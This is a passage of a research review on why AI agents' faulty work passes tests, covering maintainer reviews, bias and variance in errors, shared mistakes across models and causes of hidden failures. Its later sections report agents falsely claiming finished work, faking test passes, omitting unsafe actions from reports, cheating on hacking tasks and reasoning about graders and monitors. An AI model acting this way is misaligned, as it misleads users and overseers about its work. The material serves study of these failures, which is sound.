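Tests give programmers an unusually good automatic check on new code. But a project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge each proposed change (a "pull request"), also need code that they can understand and change later.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed all the tests, and found that none was ready to merge.

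| Fault | Among the 4 that passed | Among the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from failures of core function, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing submissions. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work could still be useful. The sample is tiny, and both projects have unusually high standards. Many of these faults, such as missing documentation, would be obvious to a maintainer, though the tests can't detect them.

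A larger follow-up, METR (2026), asked four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

Maintainers sometimes reject good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged about half of the agents' passing patches, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading.

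METR sorted the rejections into faults in core function, damage to other code, poor code quality and other reasons. Many of the rejected patches had fundamental functional errors, not just poor style, according to *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news article about the study in The Decoder.

The reasons also changed between successive Claude models:

- From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers also found more faults in core function among those that passed.
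- From 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the share that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems.
- From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main change was better code quality.

The first step looks like the proposed shift from obvious failures to plausible errors. In the later steps, the remaining faults became less serious. If this pattern holds more generally, errors that pass the tests may become more common for a while as agents improve, and then less serious, but results from four Claude models on one benchmark aren't enough to establish that.

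METR also found weak evidence that the share of patches maintainers would accept was rising more slowly than the share that passed the tests. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, and it shrank when METR included only models that were the best available when they came out. The study doesn't cover any model newer than Sonnet 4.5. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review.

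Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding benchmarks that tests from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

Many kinds of work have no equivalent of a test suite. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at four AI companies. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or making code faster. They did much worse on problems that required strategic judgment or predicting an adversary's behaviour. These problems are also hard for reasons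 other than checking the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification. Still, some of the agents' weakest work was in areas where a user would struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### How an error message becomes a false report

In all these cases, the agent's own work contained the mistake. In the "fail-plausible" incidents that Wu documents, the original fault was somewhere else in the system. The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" came about as follows:

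1. Every night, a scheduled job collected material from about 290 notes. A model summarised the notes in batches, and a second stage looked for themes across the summaries.
2. One piece of text from the web contained a malformed character. The program crashed while writing its request to the model, which left the request incomplete.
3. The software that passes requests to the model rejected the incomplete request with an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
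4. The job's logging function wrote this error to the channel that carried results, not the separate channel for errors.
5. The next program read the results channel and stored the error messages as if they were summaries.
6. The model in the second stage received these messages with an instruction to find themes, and its analysis of the supposed crisis went out to the user.

No step after the third treated the error as an error. Agents in Kraishan's experiments noticed about nine in ten explicit errors from their tools, but those errors arrived as the results of tool calls. Here the model had good reason to think the messages were the notes it was supposed to summarise. Wu made several repairs and considers the most important to be a change of a few characters that sent the log messages to the error channel.

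Three of the 22 incidents in the study followed a similar pattern. In one, the system stored an automated alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model presented its reply as a follow-up to the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. In another, a weekly review got no response from its model, so a simple backup script sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written it. A system can therefore produce plausible but false output without a language model.

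In the third, the system gave a model a list of the day's research papers as background for an evening digest. The model inferred that the user's own project had been released, and announced a version that existed only in the project's internal notes.

Wu's remedies include keeping error messages out of the model's input, labelling where each piece of information came from, and instructing the model not to invent facts. After these changes, unsupported claims of the kinds Wu targeted fell by 53% to 92% in one of the affected jobs. Wu made several changes at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

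The system ran mainly on open Qwen models, and a stronger model might have recognised a batch of error messages as errors. A stronger model is less likely to have prevented the false release announcement, because the background material was true and the model misjudged how it related to the user.

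## Are the remaining errors random or systematic?

A plausible error is hard to notice in a single run, but a second run may expose it. If two runs of the same task disagree, at least one is wrong. Repeating the task only exposes random errors, which vary from run to run. A systematic error appears in every run, and the repetition may make it look more trustworthy.

Suppose the shop asks three refund agents to propose a refund for the faulty lamp, ten times each, before it pays the customer. The correct amount is still $54.

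| | Amounts proposed in ten runs | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $60 every time | $60 (wrong) |
| Agent B | $54 six times; $49, $60, $64 and $90 once each | $54 (right) |
| Agent C | $54 three times; $60 five times; $49 and $90 once each | $60 (wrong) |

Agent A gives the same answer on every run, so rerunning it would not reveal a problem. Two runs of agent B would disagree about 60% of the time, which would reveal a problem, and a majority vote would correct its errors. Rerunning agent C would also reveal a problem, but the vote would select the wrong amount. The vote has to happen before the agent issues any refund, because ten completed runs would issue ten refunds.

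### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard statistical formula to separate the two kinds of error:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much single runs differ from that average. If a run either passes or fails a task, and *p* is the chance that it passes, the error is 1 − *p*. This is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)², and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*).

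| | Runs passed | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Agent B | 6 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Agent C | 3 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |

On a single pass/fail task, incoherence is the success rate. Across many tasks, it is the chance that rerunning the task from a randomly chosen failed run would produce a pass. Hägele and colleagues used this version for coding, treating each of a task's software tests as a separate pass or fail. For multiple-choice questions, their version also counts switching between different wrong answers as variance.

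The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, with each question run at least 30 times. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), questions about the model's attitude to things like being switched off, and real software bugs from SWE-bench.

Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since models also think longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. Runs that were longer than the median for that question had much more incoherent errors than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may therefore be a warning sign, but that isn't a reason to make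 models think less.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Separately, the researchers trained very small models, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so their remaining errors were more incoherent.

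Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, because many actions can't be undone.

### Objections to the measure

The word "incoherence" drew the most criticism. In ordinary English it suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour, but in the paper it is only a ratio. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon afterwards, notes that a model with almost no errors could score as highly incoherent, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

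Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, defended the ratio itself because the aim was to learn what errors look like when they occur, not how common they are. That is reasonable, but the ratio is easy to misread. If a model never solves a task, its incoherence on that task is zero. If its successor solves the task in three runs of ten, that improvement raises incoherence to 30%.

According to the same critique, in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main settings showed a robust increase. Those two were the experiment with very small models and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence, and neither provides much evidence about today's agents. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues themselves call the relationship between incoherence and intelligence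 inconsistent.

The result for reasoning length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may be able to justify fewer of the possible answers than a long one. If so, short runs would agree with each other more often because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them. This would undermine the idea that long reasoning makes a model erratic, but users would still have good reason to repeat an unusually long run.

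Faulty grading can also distort the measure. If the answer key is wrong or a test rejects a valid solution, a model that is right every time appears to make a systematic error.

### How often the same agent fails again

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants in eight simulated lives, each lasting 60 days. Each life contained 24 problems, called targets, that the agent had to discover and deal with in time. In one target, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. Six systems each attempted all 192 targets three times, with success rates from 23.6% for Grok to 61.6% for Astra.

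Of the 2,096 failures, 64.8% came from targets that the same system failed in all three runs. A system that fails often will sometimes fail the same target three times by chance. If each system's failures had been spread randomly over the targets, the share would have been about 41%, judging by the published success rates. Failures therefore clearly recurred on the same targets more often than chance would predict, but 64.8% overstates the systematic share.

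The other 35.2% of failures came from targets that the system resolved in one or both of its other runs. A rerun would therefore have succeeded after 18% to 35% of failures. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls this share the error incoherence, so most of the error in OptionWorld was bias.

The failures of Astra, the strongest system, were less consistent across attempts. The published counts imply that about 38% of its failures were on targets it failed every time, compared with 68% for the other five systems together. If failures were random, these shares would have been about 15% and 44%. Astra also ran in a different scaffold, so the difference may not come from the model.

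Three failures don't prove that an agent made the same mistake three times. An agent with a 20% chance of resolving a target will fail all three runs about half the time. Zhang and colleagues also describe agents that understood a problem every time but didn't always act on it. DeepSeek found the same conflict in a pension record in all three runs. In two of them it took a step to protect the user's record, but in the third it waited for another document and never acted.

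An error can also persist within a run. After one agent's request was rejected, it wrote in its notes that it had to wait for another record. The rejection had imposed no such condition, but the agent was still waiting days later. A run started from scratch might avoid this error, but one that started with the same notes would probably repeat it.

Random failures are common on other benchmarks too. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), 22.5% of the combinations of model and task on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, had mixed outcomes across runs. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures this for 15 agents on τ-bench and GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. For each task, it calculates

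consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is again the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed. An agent that succeeds in nine runs of ten scores 0.64, but so does one that fails in nine of ten.

A high consistency score does not always mean that an agent performs well. The least accurate agent on the tracker, which solves 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. An agent that solves 50.3% scores 0.55, and one that solves 79.0% scores 0.87. Princeton's researchers report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this may be because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that small models reliably fail the tasks that are beyond them.

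The tracker also combines consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. Over two years of new models, this score rose much more slowly than accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Agreement between runs can still help a user decide which results to trust. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they took at most two different sequences of actions across repeated runs, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. But on hard tasks, the relationship reversed for three of the four models. If the errors on hard tasks are systematic, agreement on those tasks is weak evidence of a correct answer.

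### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a mistake is specific to one model, a check by a different model may reveal it even when rerunning the first model can't. This is one reason developers use one model to check another. The check is less useful when the two models make similar mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of this similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

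CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 9%, so they would agree on 52% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident choice.

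Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither.

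Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, where many models can choose the same tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key could also make models appear to share mistakes, because accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

Newer work suggests that shared errors limit what a group of models can achieve:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The weaker models' votes probably account for part of that gap.
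- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on open-ended mathematics. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, about twice the rate predicted from how similar the models were in pairs. No way of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems.
- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' votes produced fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the gains were often small, such as 0.2 per 100 questions on TruthfulQA and 1.4 on WorldSense.

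Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a model from another family may not help much. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In one test, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, this should, by the formula, reduce shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, but they actually fell to 8.9%. Halving each model's own error rate would help much more.

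### Shared failures among agents

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind on agents. It covers 19 coding agents, built from 14 models and eight scaffolds, on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Every agent failed 55 of the tasks, every agent solved 29, and some but not all agents solved the other 416. Agents with the same model agreed on far more tasks than agents with the same scaffold, so keeping the model and changing the scaffold is a poor way to get an independent attempt.

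Twelve of the 55 unsolved tasks needed changes to at most ten lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. In one, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution for high-definition screens and then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reloaded the figure. The correct fix was three lines long. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the twelve failures to gaps in the agents' understanding of how the parts of the software work together, though overly strict tests may explain some of them.

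Different agents also often fail on different targets. In OptionWorld, the five systems that shared a scaffold produced 425 cases in which a system failed a target in all three runs. In 305 of these (72%), another of the five resolved the target at least once. Only 24 of the 192 targets were unresolved after all 15 attempts, three by each system.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports a similar mixture from ten models on 157 planning tasks in simulated environments. GPT-6 Astra completed 126 tasks. Other models completed 16 of the 31 it failed, and no model completed the remaining 15, which included all eight tasks that involved sitting down. Each model had only one attempt per task, so Astra might have completed some of the 16 on a second try.

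Models can also reach the same kind of failure in different ways. The three models in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* had similar failures, but Gemini often abandoned a correct first idea after finding conflicting information online. Claude models worked in a steadier pattern, however difficult the task was.

### Which findings fit together

The findings of *The Hot Mess of AI* and OptionWorld are compatible. Errors can become more random as runs get longer and still be mostly systematic. For example, if incoherence rose from 10% to 30% of the error, bias would still account for the other 70%. An agent can also repeat a mistake that other models avoid, as happened in most of OptionWorld's persistent failures.

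The difference between multiple-choice tests and agents' tasks comes partly from how errors are measured. Kim and colleagues count identical wrong answers, while most agent benchmarks record only whether a run failed. Randomness also makes agents look more different than they are. If an agent has an even chance of passing each task in a set, two runs of the same agent will both fail only about a third of the tasks that at least one of them fails. Chance may therefore partly explain the small overlap between the equally successful coding agents described earlier.

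It is less clear how errors change as agents become more capable. In both 2025 studies, more accurate models gave wrong answers that were more alike, but Astra had the least persistent failures in OptionWorld, and model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. These results are compatible because a model's answers could vary more between runs while its most common mistake becomes more like other models' mistakes. None of these studies measured both variation between runs and similarity between models on the same agents over successive generations.

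They also don't show whether plausible errors are more systematic than conspicuous ones. The closest example of errors that are both plausible and systematic comes from the twelve small coding tasks. The best agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten, so many of its patches probably looked reasonable. None of the other 18 agents produced a patch that passed either.

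## Why do hidden failures outlast visible ones?

There are four main explanations, and more than one may be right. They make different predictions, so researchers can test some of them separately.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Selection: people and software fix the failures they can see | Hidden failures become a larger share even if agents are no more prone to them |
| Error recovery: agents work around obstacles that used to stop them | Hidden failures follow obstacles, such as a missing file |
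| Reward for looking successful: training pays for a convincing report | Hidden failures are most common where work is hard to check, and depend on what the model believes about its grader |
| Early stopping: limits on length push agents to finish too soon | Agents skip work as they approach the limit, and skip less when the limit rises |

### Fixing what people can see

Developers can only fix failures that they or their software detect. A crash appears in the logs, but a refund of $60 instead of $54 gives nobody a reason to act. As developers fix the visible failures, hidden ones can become a larger share of the total even while their number falls, as the earlier comparisons of older and newer agents showed.

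Selection almost certainly explains part of the shift, because it requires only that developers fix visible problems faster than hidden ones. For example, they have built scaffolds that stop loops and prevent malformed calls. It is unclear how much of the shift selection explains. It also explains only why hidden failures survive, not why agents produce them or report them as successes.

Developers select for how a model behaves as well as for working software, and the results can be hard to interpret. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an OpenAI study of how models reason about graders and monitors, includes a test that gives the model a reason to falsify a log. Before safety training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9%. In the released model, those figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the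 model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

### Working around obstacles

An agent that stops when a file is missing fails visibly. An agent that tries to work around the problem may succeed, but it may also produce a result that only looks successful. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) simulated ordinary errors, such as missing files and unavailable web pages, in 2,000 runs. The agents usually kept trying. In about two-thirds of runs, they did something the researchers considered unsafe, such as searching through unrelated files, and their final reports left out about half of these actions.

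In one run, an agent requested a data file and got a "not found" error. It then tried a search engine's cached copy and received a web page instead of the data. It treated the page's code as a table, analysed it and reported the meaningless results as findings. A less persistent agent would have told the user that the file was missing.

This is fairly strong evidence that recovering from errors creates opportunities for hidden failures. Jha and colleagues found only three unsafe actions in 406 successful runs of the same tasks without errors. However, the study counted unsafe actions, and an agent can take one and still complete the task correctly.

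Error recovery doesn't explain why agents don't report what they did. Jha and colleagues found no clear relationship between reporting and a model's size or generation. The scaffold seemed to matter more, since GPT-5 reported 86% of its more serious unsafe actions in one scaffold and 54% in another. Part of this difference may be because the scaffolds led the model to take different kinds of unsafe actions.

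### Paying for the report instead of the work

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, relates a case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to do this as follows:

1. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt.
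2. If the work is hard to check, the grader relies on what it can see, which may be little more than the final report.
3. Training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.
4. On harder tasks, the work takes more effort and succeeds less often, but a claim that the work is done still takes only a sentence.
5. A grader that can't tell finished work from a false claim gives both the same score, so training reinforces the claim whether or not the work behind it exists.

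The hypothetical figures below show why difficulty matters. A success earns 1 point, a failure the agent admits earns nothing, and the grader catches 40% of false claims of success.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that real work succeeds | 95% | 30% |
| Points deducted for effort | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average score for trying and reporting honestly | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average score for claiming success without doing the work | 0.60 | 0.60 |

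Honest work scores higher on the easy task even with this mediocre grader, but on the hard task it would score higher only if the grader caught more than 90% of false claims. Training reinforces whatever raised the score, so the model can learn to make false claims without planning any deception.

Rewarding honest admissions of failure would help, but it could also reward giving up. If an admission earned 0.8 points, an honest attempt at the hard task would average 0.66 and score higher than the false claim, but an agent that gave up immediately would get 0.8. A developer can avoid this by rewarding admissions only on tasks that it knows the agent can't complete.

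OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. After o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for instance because a tool was broken.

| Share of responses classified as deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
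| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

These results moderately support the explanation. The behaviour fell after OpenAI changed what it rewarded, but GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways. The first three tests closely resemble the new training tasks, and the proportional fall was smallest in the conversations. The conversation figures come from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI estimates that about a fifth of its flags are wrong.

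### Greenblatt's argument

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt applies this explanation to a broader pattern of behavior. Greenblatt had mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large unsupervised projects. The models skipped parts of tasks, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks they also cheated fairly often and didn't make this clear in their reports.

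In one project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async" code, which lets a program switch between tasks while it waits. The model wrote async versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, the model said it hadn't.

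Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, and suspects it comes mainly from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. On this view, the model has picked up a mix of habits that scored well in training, rather than a single hidden goal. These habits include leaving out the parts most likely to fail visibly and writing narrow tests that are sure to pass.

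The pattern of skipped work fits this account. Opus 4.5 tended to skip parts that were harder, more likely to go wrong and difficult for a program to check. A merely careless model would presumably skip some of the easily checked parts too.

But these are one person's observations, without counts or a comparison group. Greenblatt acknowledges that he is guessing at the models' motives and that this way of using them probably makes the problems more common than in ordinary coding. The post is better evidence that the behaviour exists than of its cause.

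### The wrong lesson from a correct grader

Even when the grader makes no mistakes, training can also produce a bad habit. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run right, and it kept doing so when researchers moved the coin.

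An agent could learn to write confident reports in the same way. If nearly every confident report in training came with finished work, the reward would have been correct each time, but the model might still learn to write the report without learning that it had to finish the work first. In that case, a better grader would not be enough. The developer would also need training tasks in which a confident report doesn't always come with finished work.

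OpenAI's impossible tasks both penalise false claims and break the link between confidence and success, so we can't tell from GPT-5's improvement which explanation is right. The metagaming study is weak evidence for misgeneralization. During the part of o3's training that it examined, the model increasingly reasoned about graders, but OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking. That count would miss hacks nobody noticed, and it might not include a slightly overstated report that the grader accepted.

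### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Changing what a model believes its grader wants should change its behaviour if it is trying to satisfy the grader, but not if it writes confident reports out of habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

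The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers used training to convey the preferences because a model might think a statement in the prompt was a test. Both copies then did a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to finish the task.

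| Runs in which the model broke its promise | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewards finishing | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, explains why the documents set the grader against another authority. Documents that mentioned only the grader might have led the model to assume that users wanted the same thing, or might have drawn its attention to one option. In a separate test of coding style, the models followed the grader more as training went on, while their preferences among other authorities changed little.

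This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it is weaker evidence about false claims of success. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, OpenAI never released these versions, and the main test measured broken promises rather than false reports. A model that has learned to pursue its grader's approval instead of the intended task has also arguably misgeneralized. The experiment is therefore evidence against a blind habit, but it doesn't show that graders had been rewarding false claims.

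Other experiments changed a model's beliefs partway through a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, had to make a program draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds without changing the chart's appearance. If the model failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work marked as a draft. The model could see that the project's automatic check of speed and appearance was temporarily off.

In one run, the model met the time limit by altering the chart's colours and marked the work as ready. Experimenters reran the model many times from a point shortly before this decision. When they told it that the check was back on, it no longer passed off the altered chart as finished. Telling it that the check was still off had little effect. The belief that nobody would catch the fault was therefore a cause of the behaviour in this case, though the behaviour occurred in only 2 of 77 full runs.

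A different run gave the opposite result. The speed measurements were unreliable, and the model reasoned that the program would be fast enough on a quieter machine. When rerun from a point late in this run, it marked the work as ready 73 times out of 96. When the experimenters told it that the check was back on, it did so 55 times out of 57, often noting that it could try again if the check failed. The model seemed to be reasoning wishfully rather than avoiding detection, but a user would have received the same unsupported claim either way.

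DeepSeek V4 Pro's behavior also depended on how success was scored. One task included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. When partial success got no credit, the model was more than ten times as likely to write a program that faked a pass as when it got partial credit. This fits the invented figures above, in which false claims score best when an honest failure scores nothing.

These experiments show fairly clearly that beliefs about checks and scores can cause false success, at least in this model. They don't show that the tendency came from training. They also suggest that planned deception is only part of the problem. When models left a fault out of a report, they often wrote no plan to mislead in their reasoning, only that it was time to summarise the work.

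### Running out of room

A model may also stop early because training discouraged long runs. Some developers deduct points for length. A run that exceeds the context limit may also end before the agent can submit anything, so a model could learn to finish before it reaches the limit.

Greenblatt's experience partly fits this explanation. Opus 4.5 could read 200,000 tokens at once, and it often declared a task finished just before it ran out. Opus 4.6 could read a million and left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to the larger limit. But it tended to start cutting corners around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well below its limit. The context limit therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a habit learned under an older limit could produce the same pattern.

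Pressure to be brief has caused at least one documented problem. In April 2026, a director at the chipmaker AMD published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Nolan reports that Anthropic later blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders had taught models to write long answers because these looked thorough. Long answers cost more, so developers pushed models to be concise. Models pushed too far do less than users asked.

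Coding agents also stop early when they are far from any limit. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that guess which tests an evaluation will run, write a few easy tests of their own and stop as soon as these pass. In an example it cites from Google DeepMind, an agent's only test checks that a function returns an empty list when given an empty list. The agent then writes a function that always returns an empty list, and the test passes.

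The agent doesn't alter the tests or exploit a loophole, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, and monitors that look for cheating don't flag it. Fu attributes early stopping to guesses about the grader, which would make it an example of the third explanation. The evidence is limited to a practitioner's observations and other people's research, with no controlled test of the cause.

Length limits also can't explain why agents don't say their work is incomplete. An agent that has run out of room can say so in one sentence. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review folders. The agents had room for all the material, but most of their incomplete reviews still misled the user.

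### Capability limits and product defects

A sceptic could argue that agents report false successes because they can't tell that their work is wrong. The agents in Advani's data, from around 2024, were much weaker than today's and already reported false successes often. Greenblatt concedes that many of the examples could come from a lack of ability. When Opus relaxed a constraint in a hard task, for instance, it may not have understood why the constraint mattered.

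Lack of ability is a poor explanation when the model has the relevant information. In one case, a model ran a script to set up some computers, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and told Greenblatt the task was done. Opus 4.5 would usually admit that it hadn't completed its instructions as soon as Greenblatt asked. This doesn't prove that it knew all along, because a direct question may lead the model to check something it hadn't considered before. Fu also observed that simply forcing agents to continue improves their work a lot, which is further evidence that they could have done more.

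If the problem were mainly a lack of ability, it should shrink as models improve. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked for a related trend by giving models hacking tasks with rules about what they could attack. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution, but more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, sometimes perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

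Others see the problem as a product defect that companies have commercial reasons to fix. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 supports this view. OpenAI has also tested "confessions", in which a model answers a request and then reports separately on whether it complied. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* explains that rewarding confessions should teach a model to admit misbehaviour without affecting its task performance. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that the confessions were usually accurate in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Confessions would help users only if someone asked for them and acted on them.

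The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagrees that the trend is favourable. He told Nolan that recent leading models are far more prone than earlier ones to cheat and lie to achieve a goal. Commercial pressure can also worsen models' behaviour, since Bengio attributes some of the laziness to training that discourages them from using too much computing power.

Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix the problems that are easy to notice and measure, but is more doubtful about the rest. Customers will complain about an agent that stops halfway through a program, but they may never find a subtle flaw in a research report. If so, commercial pressure would remove mostly visible failures, and hidden ones would make up a larger share of those that remain.

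### Greenblatt's forecast

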